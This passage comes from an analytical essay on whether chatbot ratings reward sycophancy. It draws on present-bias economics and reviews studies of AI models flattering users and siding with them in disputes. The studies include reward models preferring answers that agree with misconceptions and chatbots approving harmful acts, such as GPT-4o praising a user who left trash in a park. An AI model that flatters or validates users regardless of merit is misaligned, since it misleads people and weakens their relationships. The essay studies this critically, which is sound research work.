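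The size of β makes a big difference to the midnight example. A user who knows how much trouble A will cause will pick it tonight, against their own judgment a week earlier, only if that trouble is between 6 and 6/β. The upper limit is 12 if β is 0.5, about 7.3 at Fedyk's 0.82, and about 6.5 at 0.927. At the measured values, present bias changes the choice only when the trouble slightly outweighs the satisfaction. If the trouble were 10, β would have to be below 0.6 for present bias to explain the choice. Someone who risks a serious break with a sister for one evening's satisfaction has more likely misjudged the trouble it will cause, or is too angry to think about it.

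O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when an unpleasant task has a delayed reward, even a tiny present bias can do a naive person serious harm, because each postponement seems to matter little and they keep putting the task off. Apologizing is one such task. If an assistant talks a user into leaving an apology until tomorrow, the user loses very little by waiting one day, but may still not have apologized a year later.

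### Whether a rating is a choice between now and later

This model doesn't fit a thumbs-up well. By the time users tap it, they have read the answer and had whatever pleasure it gives. The tap itself doesn't change their payoff tonight or tomorrow, so there is nothing for β to shrink. Present bias also doesn't make people believe false things, so the first user in the table could call A bad advice and still send the message.

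So if present-biased users do give A a thumbs-up, they may be answering a different question. Someone who takes the rating to mean "did you like that?" will ignore any later effects. Their ratings will look like those of a user with a β of zero, even if they have no present bias at all. This problem is much easier to fix than weak willpower, since the company can ask a clearer question.

A few users may rate with training in mind, hoping to influence the answers they get later. Under the model, present bias shouldn't stop these users from preferring B, because they are choosing for the future, like the office workers who ordered fruit for next week.

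Choosing between two answers side by side fits present bias more closely, because the user generally continues the conversation with the one they pick. Someone who picks A to have the cutting version ready to send is in the same position as someone reaching for the Mars bar. But they have already read both answers and could copy either, so even here the rating is partly separate from the temptation to send the cutting version.

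Paid raters are even further removed, since they have no stake in the quarrel. Present bias could affect them through the work itself, because comparing two long answers is tiresome now and the benefit comes later, as with transcribing Greek letters. Laibson's lecture includes a simple model of such work, in which effort e lowers utility by e²/2 immediately and raises it by e later. A person planning ahead chooses e = 1 but, when the time comes, chooses e = β. A rater with β = 0.8 would intend to read everything properly but put in only 80% of the intended effort. Such skimming mostly makes ratings noisier, and it would favor flattery only if flattering answers look better at a glance. If contractors who read carefully also prefer flattery, present bias can't be the reason.

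### Coming back to the chatbot

Opening the app again is much more like the choices economists study. The user gets companionship, relief or entertainment tonight, then faces the lost sleep or unwritten essay tomorrow. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI already track these return visits.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured this kind of problem for social media in a randomized experiment with two treatments. One paid people to cut down for a while. They kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. People who could set limits cut their use substantially, which suggests a self-control problem, since someone without one would have no use for a limit. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people overlook how habits form and are only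 partly aware of their own lack of self-control.

A later policy brief by the same economists, also titled *Digital addiction*, says the experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, and attributes about one-third of social media use to digital addiction. Nobody can observe that share directly. The economists estimated it by fitting an economic model to the results, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

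Present bias does more harm when a behavior is habit-forming. If tonight's session makes the user want another one tomorrow, some of the harm comes later, and the user discounts it by β. This could well apply to a chatbot that someone talks to every night for comfort, but the one-third figure doesn't carry over. People also use chatbots for tasks where the effort comes first. A tutor that makes a student work through calculus is unpleasant tonight but useful in June, so present bias would lead the student to use it too little. A company that judged both products by return visits would overrate the comforting chatbot and underrate the tutor.

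Competition might correct some of this. Laibson starts his lecture by observing that teachers set deadlines and employers make people clock in, although hardly anyone asks for these constraints and few institutions advertise them. He suggests that people choose schools and jobs partly by how satisfied earlier students and workers are when they look back, so an institution that supplies some discipline will do well even if its students or workers think they don't need any. He expects this to fail where the consequences take years to appear, or where people trust their own forecasts over other people's experience. People choosing a chatbot may well trust their own forecasts, since they can try it themselves in a minute.

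A developer could check for present bias by adapting the snack experiment to its own users. On Sunday afternoon, it would show them examples from a blunt assistant and a flattering one and ask which they want to talk to on Thursday night. On Thursday night, it would let them choose again. Present bias would be a plausible explanation if many people switched from the blunt assistant to the flattering one, few switched the other way, and nobody had learned anything new in between. However, people might also switch because they had a bad day on Thursday.

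## Evidence that people rate agreement and flattery highly

The user with the angry message gave a higher rating to Answer A, which praised the draft. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether people generally rate answers this way. They do, but when two answers are otherwise equal, people prefer the more agreeable one only slightly more than half the time. The most striking results come from experiments that compared flattery with open disapproval, which most honest advisers wouldn't offer.

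### Agreeing with claims and approving of people

An assistant is factually sycophantic when it goes along with a false claim that anyone could check, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France. It is socially sycophantic when it approves of a user's actions, feelings or self-image more than they deserve. An answer can be socially sycophantic without being factually sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you," which flatters the user by contradicting them.

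Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal disputes than in factual questions because there is no answer key. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) got around this by showing AI models the same dispute from both sides. It started with 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the writer in every post, and GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other person's point of view. A model with a consistent view might disagree with Reddit about who was at fault, but it shouldn't usually clear both people. On average, the 11 models cleared both in 48% of cases. The Claude and Gemini models did so in 15% and one of the Llama models in 68%. Some disputes are nobody's fault, so the ideal figure may not be zero, but that doesn't easily explain such large differences between models.

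A model that avoids one kind of sycophancy may still show the other. Gemini was the least socially sycophantic model in these tests and GPT-4o was among the most, but an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues found GPT-4o less factually sycophantic than Gemini.

### Which answers win comparisons

Much of the research on ratings goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset, along with the record of which answer people had preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. Each feature got a score φ (phi) of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted this formula to people's choices:

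P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each α (alpha) is a weight estimated during fitting. The formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward difference split into 23 named parts, so the weights show which features people reward. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used for fitting, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

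Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. People also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user would be preferred over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

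Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer agreed with the user. To make it as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The other answer corrected the user, with or without an explanation.

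The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers comparing agreeing answers with explained corrections also mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

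The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from comparing a polished argument with an unexplained correction, and a liking for fuller answers could account for much of it. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, they had been fooled rather than flattered. This is a real problem for training, but a more accurate assistant or a rater with a search engine would help. Neither would do much for the user who enjoys hearing that the angry message is excellent.

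Developers have long since replaced the five assistants in the paper, which included Claude 2 and GPT-4. But people made the choices in the dataset, and there is no obvious reason their preference for agreement would have changed.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues looked for social sycophancy in newer preference data. They examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets. One of these, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by an AI model rather than by people.

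| Feature of the answer | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 38% | 33% |
| Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | 58% | 54% |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 18% | 19% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. In 10,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, hedging was again more common in preferred answers (47%) than in rejected ones (41%), while validation was rare in both.

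These gaps are small. If each answer in a pair validates the user independently of the other, only the preferred answer validates in 0.38 × 0.67 ≈ 25% of pairs, and only the rejected answer does in 0.33 × 0.62 ≈ 20%. So when only one answer validates, it is the preferred answer about 55% of the time. The true figure is probably a bit higher, because two answers to the same question tend to be alike. The 55% estimate is close to the 56% from 2023 and to the 55 to 45 split in the sister example, which produced a reward difference of 0.20. A preference this small does much harm only if training magnifies it.

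### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues, writing in *Science* in March 2026, gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third was 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved in 47% of cases where they took a clear position. One Reddit poster had left bags of trash hanging from a tree after finding no bins in a park. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, while a human reader replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home.

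The paper's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans," but news reports differ on what this means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a relative figure: a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to take the user's side. The Decoder gives the gap in percentage points, from 38 to 55 points above a human rate of 39%.

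The Decoder correctly reads the figure as percentage points. If it were a relative increase over the 39% rate for people, the models would affirm users about 58% of the time (39 × 1.49 ≈ 58). The study's preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lists a rate for each model on the advice questions, and the lowest is 77%. The average is about 87%, which is about 48 points higher than the rate for people, or 2.2 times as high. The 49 in the headline is close to the average of the paper's figures for its three sets of prompts, which are 48, 51 and 47.

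These rates leave out every answer that didn't clearly approve or disapprove, which was most of them. Across all the answers in the preprint, human advisers explicitly approved of the user's actions in 12% and disapproved in 19%. GPT-5 approved in 39% and disapproved in 4%. Mistral-7B approved in 11%, slightly less often than people did, but disapproved in only 3%. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7% of its answers. So part of the gap, and nearly all of it for a few models, arises because the models criticized users less often than people did.

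But people on Reddit may be unusually willing to criticize. Nearly all of the 3,027 human answers were Reddit comments, and only 39 came from professional advice columnists. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that arguing is the norm on Reddit. They instead recruited ordinary people as advisers and gave them much the same instructions as ChatGPT-5.5. The AI advisers affirmed what the other person planned to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. These figures include implicit approval, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap clearly doesn't depend on Reddit.

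### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be wrong. In one dispute, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Each participant read one reply saying that they were either in the right or in the wrong.

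In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7. The score for willingness to repair the relationship combines responses to three statements, about apologizing, making things better and changing one's own behavior.

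| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

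People also rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15% higher and trusted the adviser more. In the first and third experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. These ratings would have led a company to prefer the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they measured the difference between approval and condemnation. The researchers explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Answer B in the sister example, which suggests waiting until morning and mentions the user's part in the quarrel, is much milder than condemnation, so the difference in ratings between A and B would probably be smaller than the one found here.

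That difference was modest to begin with. In the live chats, the chatbot told one group of participants for eight turns that something they had really done was unjustified and immoral. They rated the quality of its answers only 0.46 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than participants who were told they had been right. So the result also shows that people can take a lot of criticism from a chatbot without thinking it useless.

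The approving model in the live chats may also not have been sycophantic in every case. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could side with either person. Presumably, some participants were in the right and the model was correct to tell them so. But it would have approved whatever they had done, which is a good reason not to rely on it even when it is right.

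The first experiment also varied the tone. Half of the replies were neutral and machine-like, and the other half sounded like a close friend, even when they disapproved. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and a friendly tone didn't significantly raise quality ratings. This suggests that assistants can be warm without taking the user's side.

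### Politics and a gift to charity

People also like agreement when the subject is politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the first experiment was about gun control, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

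Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to chatbots that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones when given the option. This preference test is closer to the side-by-side choices that companies collect than the quarrel experiments were, because each person in those experiments saw only one version. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain.

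The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts, which agreeable chatbots usually offer together. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. People enjoyed the validation, but the one-sided facts were what changed their views. If this holds for personal advice, an assistant could keep much of the validation people enjoy while dropping much of the one-sided information that misleads them. It might tell a user who is angry with their sister that the anger makes sense, and then describe the quarrel as the sister probably sees it.

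In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who talked to the AI rated it 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic, and 0.92 more trustworthy, than those who talked to a person rated their adviser.

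The data give only weak support to the idea that people trusted the AI because it agreed with them. Among people with an AI adviser, the correlation between perceived sycophancy and trust was 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation between trust and how rational the adviser seemed was 0.80. People may well have trusted the AI mainly because it did more work. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, gave more facts about the charity, and explained its recommendations more often.

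ChatGPT-5.5 did adapt to the people it advised, though. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Neither the AI's advice nor the human advisers' seems to have changed what people did. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. High ratings for an adviser are therefore poor evidence that its advice had much effect, good or bad.

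### Whether people notice the flattery

People notice when a chatbot agrees with them. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI advisers an average of 5.68 out of 7 on statements such as "The advisor reassured me that my initial plan was good," but they didn't seem to hold this against the advisers. The more sycophantic they found an adviser, the less manipulative they thought it was, and this was equally true of human advisers. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

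In the quarrel experiments, some participants praised the approving model as "objective" or "fair." Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint that 7% of people who talked to the approving model in the live chats described it as unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the disapproving model. These figures include only people who happened to mention bias, but there is no sign that the rest had recognized the flattery.

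Users have an understandable reason to rate agreement highly. To a user who is fairly sure they were right in a quarrel, an adviser who agrees seems accurate and one who disagrees seems mistaken. The worry is that the same chatbot would have told the other person that they were right, which the user can't see from their own conversation. ELEPHANT could detect this because it presented both sides of each quarrel to the same model.

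Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't address this. In the second quarrel experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written it. The other half, who were told that an AI had written it, rated the reply lower for quality and trust, but its approval influenced them just as much. In the donation experiment, people rated AI advisers above human ones, but that experiment compared real conversations in which the AI gave much longer answers, while the quarrel experiment changed only the label on identical replies. The AI label seems to lower ratings somewhat, but a fuller answer can raise them by more.

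Neither the quarrel experiments nor the donation experiment told people, before collecting ratings, that the chatbot would take their side whatever they had done. The preprint suggests that people's preferences might shift once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. In the live-chat experiment, the researchers told participants that they had assigned the AI to agree or disagree, but only after everyone had filled in the questionnaire. Asking participants to rate the AI again at that point would have taken a minute or two, and would have shown how much of the higher rating depended on their believing that the AI had really weighed their case.

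Most of these ratings record what people thought within minutes of reading an answer or finishing a chat. Participants also said whether they expected to return to the chatbot, but nobody checked whether they did. The evidence that agreement raises immediate ratings is fairly strong, but showing that the same people would later take those ratings back requires a different kind of evidence.

Some users might stand by their high ratings on reflection, because they know they are being flattered and want it. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* is about people who recognize the flattery and like it anyway. A few interviews can't show how common such people are, but their attitude isn't confused. Someone who has had a miserable day may want to hear something kind without treating it as a verdict. ELEPHANT also acknowledges that validation comforts some people and misleads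 others, and that nobody has yet worked out when it is appropriate.

This objection is strongest when the chatbot validates feelings and weakest when it presents one-sided facts, because users can discount praise more easily than they can correct for facts the chatbot never mentioned. It also doesn't fit the people who called the approving model objective, since they apparently thought they were getting a fair assessment. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user wanted comfort or a fair assessment. If a company told users that the assistant would have praised any message they showed it, those who wanted a fair assessment would have a very good reason to change their rating, while those who wanted comfort would have little reason to.

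## Evidence that people revise their ratings later

The simplest way to find out whether people revise their ratings is to ask them about the same answer twice, once during the chat and again later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did this, but with only eight people. Larger studies have tested the question less directly. Some compare conversations that users did and didn't regret, and others track what people think of a chatbot over days or weeks.

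People may lower a rating later because they have thought the answer over or learned something new, such as how their sister took a message the AI helped them write. They may also have got used to that kind of answer and stopped enjoying it, as people do with a joke they have heard before, which psychologists call habituation. A drop caused by habituation is weak evidence that the first rating was wrong, since a joke can be funny the first time someone hears it.

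### Thumbs-up ratings and regret

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. By their definition, an AI disempowers people if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the classifiers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects.

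Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to quit a job. In reality distortion, Claude gives them a wrong idea of how well they would suit other jobs. In value judgment distortion, they start to care more about pay or titles than about the creative work that actually matters to them. In action distortion, Claude writes a cover letter that plays up qualifications they aren't confident in, and they send it unchanged. A single chat about the sister could involve all three, if the assistant calls her a narcissist, tells the user they are in the right and writes the message.

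The classifiers graded each kind of potential from none to severe. A user who occasionally asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild for action distortion, and one who regularly asks the assistant what to do counts as moderate. Severe cases were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

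The potential to disempower someone does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have this power over every patient, and that whether they disempower the patient depends on how they use it. Some users who ask an assistant what to do may be sensibly taking advice.

To learn how users felt about such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Thumbs-up rates were above average where there was moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. They were well below average where users showed signs of having actually acted against their values or made a value judgment that wasn't their own, but still above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

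The study compares different conversations, each with only one rating, so it doesn't show the same users liking the help at first and regretting it later. The people who complained about a message Claude had drafted are not the people who gave one a thumbs-up, and nobody knows what the complainers thought before they sent it. Some may have had doubts all along. The researchers' summary of the regretful users includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition," which suggests misgivings at the time.

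The low ratings are also partly a result of the method. The classifiers used markers such as regret or resentment in the conversation itself to identify users who had acted against their values. A user who has just told Claude that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs-up. Suppose 1,000 people send messages that Claude wrote, and 900 are content while 100 regret it. If 30 of those with regrets come back to complain and the contented users don't mention it again, the classifiers will find 30 unhappy users and almost no happy ones. The thumbs-up rate for "acted against their values" would be close to zero, but we couldn't tell from it how many of the 1,000 had changed their minds.

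Something similar may have raised the ratings given by users who adopted false beliefs. These users were identified partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes," and people who say that are presumably pleased with the conversation.

Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked, and no user saw an alternative answer to the same message. The pattern held across topics, so people enjoying conversations about relationships more than ones about software doesn't fully explain it. Timing might explain some of it, though. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. If users were also growing happier with Claude in general, conversations with this potential would be rated above the average for the whole year simply because more of them took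 place late in the year.

Still, users clearly don't rate these conversations lower at the time. Most of those who adopted false beliefs kept believing them, like the shopper who never finds out that the television isn't 8K. A company that asked them again a month later would probably get the same high ratings.

### Whether a reward model shares the users' taste

High ratings for one kind of answer affect an assistant only if the reward model learns to give higher scores to that kind of answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

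They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended at a risky point, such as the user asking the assistant to confirm a claim or tell them what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus labeled every answer as disempowering or not. In a typical disempowering answer, the assistant makes a moral decision for the user instead of asking what the user cares about.

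The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are disempowering. If the scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the chosen answer will be disempowering half the time, whether N is 2 or 32. If disempowering answers tend to score even slightly higher, they will be chosen more often as N grows.

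The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as N rose. So this reward model didn't favor them as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, possibly because its training rewarded honesty and harmlessness as well as what users enjoy. But it didn't steer the assistant away from them either. It must sometimes have scored a disempowering answer above a better available one, because otherwise the share would have dropped.

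The labels were noisy, which limits how much the test can show. Opus sometimes gave different labels to two answers with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best." The 360 prompts were also invented and chosen to be difficult, so they can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

People who use a chatbot every day might rate it differently after a month, even without rereading its old answers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

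The researchers wanted to vary how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people while changing as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it processed a conversation. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of answers, one friendly and one formal. Adding it made the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, crack jokes, claim to have feelings and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and businesslike. They created five versions by adding or subtracting the vector at full or half strength, or leaving the model unchanged. They could have instructed the model to be friendly instead, but users can override instructions much more easily than a steering vector.

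This friendliness overlaps with sycophancy but is not identical to it. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The test covered a slightly wider range of doses than the trials did.

Kirk and colleagues were interested in the distinction psychologists make between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep seeking a drug they enjoy less and less.

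After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they liked the chatbot. At the first session, the friendly versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for how engaging they were. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. The friendly and cold versions scored about the same for helpfulness throughout the month.

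Wanting was harder to measure, because the researchers paid participants to keep coming back. Once a week, they asked participants how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This sadness, which the researchers called separation distress, averaged about 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with friendlier chatbots. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Those who had talked to the friendly versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

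A month of conversation with a friendly chatbot did not improve people's scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being any more than a month with a cold one. It improved their mood slightly just after each chat, but this effect faded as well. People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics, a gap of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the political debaters had improved and the others hadn't changed. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm, though they hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random.

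The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, and people can be sad at the end of a pleasant holiday without being addicted to it. Participants could also take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, but the friendly versions got no more goodbyes on average than the cold ones.

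Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had each gone up or down, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative, and the effect there was small. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person wanted the chatbot more while liking it less.

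The authors conclude that preferences collected in a single session overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot in the long run. The data support this for engagingness. But the friendly versions were still 4 points ahead after 20 sessions, so a company that trained on ratings from the last day would still have favored them, though less strongly. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, or a little over two weeks, but the trial ended before then.

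The day 20 ratings were also about that day's conversation. Nobody asked participants whether they now thought they had been wrong to enjoy the first one. Their enjoyment faded, which is habituation. Habituation is a good reason to collect ratings from people who have used an assistant for a while, but it doesn't show that anyone rejected an earlier answer on reflection.

### When people come to value a chatbot more

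Repeated use can also raise ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. For another, it had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire. A third group talked to a chatbot that had no background information about them.

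As the days went by, people in all three groups found the chatbot more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. Personalization made little difference to most of these changes. It also made no significant difference to how much people regretted their decisions or what they had told the chatbot, although this doesn't show how much regret there was overall.

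This seems to conflict with the results from Kirk and colleagues, whose participants found emotional conversations less helpful over time than political ones. The trials differed in many ways, including length, and five days may not be long enough for people to get bored. Akbulut and colleagues also analyzed only participants who finished all five sessions. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out later, and they may well have been the ones who liked the chatbot least.

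People's growing appreciation doesn't prove that the advice was good, either. After the five days, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those whose chatbot had no personalization and those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions had become less comfortable asking other people than before the study. Some of them might regard this as a loss if someone pointed it out, but daily ratings of the chatbot's usefulness would never reveal it.

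### Following advice without feeling better for it

Developers could measure whether people act on an answer instead of what they say about it, since following advice seems to be a more serious endorsement than tapping a thumbs-up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about this measure. The study randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal matter (health, career or relationships) or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

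People followed the chatbot's advice even when a lot was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what it suggested, and more than 60% followed advice that was unusually consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Harmful advice doesn't seem to have been a major problem. The researchers reviewed the messages flagged by a filter for harmful advice and found that only 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful.

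Yet the study detected no benefit from the advice. Well-being dipped for a while after the personal conversations, perhaps because hobbies are more fun to talk about than problems. At the follow-up, well-being did not differ between people who had received personal advice and those who had chatted about their hobbies.

The advice may still have been useful. A single 20-minute chat is unlikely to change someone's general well-being weeks later, and a good tip about a sore knee might help the knee without changing how satisfied a person is with life. "Following advice" was also a loose category, since 59.5% of the people who had talked about their hobbies said they had done it too. But the result does show that when users follow a chatbot's advice, as the user who sent the angry message to the sister did, a company can't treat that as proof of a good outcome.

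Luettgau and colleagues followed up with people in this trial after they had been able to try the advice and see what happened, which was about the right time to ask them to rate it again. But the follow-up measured their well-being and whether they had acted on the advice, and neither is a second rating. Someone can follow advice, feel no happier and still think it was the right advice.

### Asking the same people again

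Of the five studies, only the one by Gebreegziabher and colleagues had people judge the same answers twice. Eight people installed a browser extension that detected when they were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for one of nine purposes, such as travel, shopping or homework, and prompted them to rate the conversation on five-point scales. When they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the exchange again and prompted them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

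Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again after an average of 44 hours. They changed many of their ratings, usually lowering them.

| What participants rated | Ratings that changed, out of 71 | Less favorable later | More favorable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Trust | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Clarity | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 20 | 3 |
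| Harmlessness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.045). With five tests, one result like that could easily be luck.

The change in trust was statistically significant and the change in clarity was not, even though all 29 changes in clarity went the same way. Those 29 changes can't be treated as independent, because they came from at most eight people, and someone in a critical mood may mark down everything they reread. If they were independent, with up and down equally likely, the odds against all 29 going the same way would be hundreds of millions to one. The reported p-value for clarity is 0.068, which is what this kind of test gives when the averages of just four people all fall. So the researchers seem to have counted people rather than conversations, which is right but leaves them with very little data.

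There was also no comparison group of people who rated a conversation again without an email prompting them. People are rarely consistent on five-point scales, so some of the changes were probably noise. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, random changes alone would move more of them down than up, because there is little room above. The repeated questions may also have influenced the ratings, since asking someone whether they would now rate an answer differently strongly suggests that they might.

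Even if the drop in trust is real, it wouldn't necessarily change what an assistant learns. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so if trust in every answer falls by the same amount after two days, the difference stays the same. Training would change only if trust in one answer fell further than trust in the other, and participants in this study rated one answer at a time rather than comparing two.

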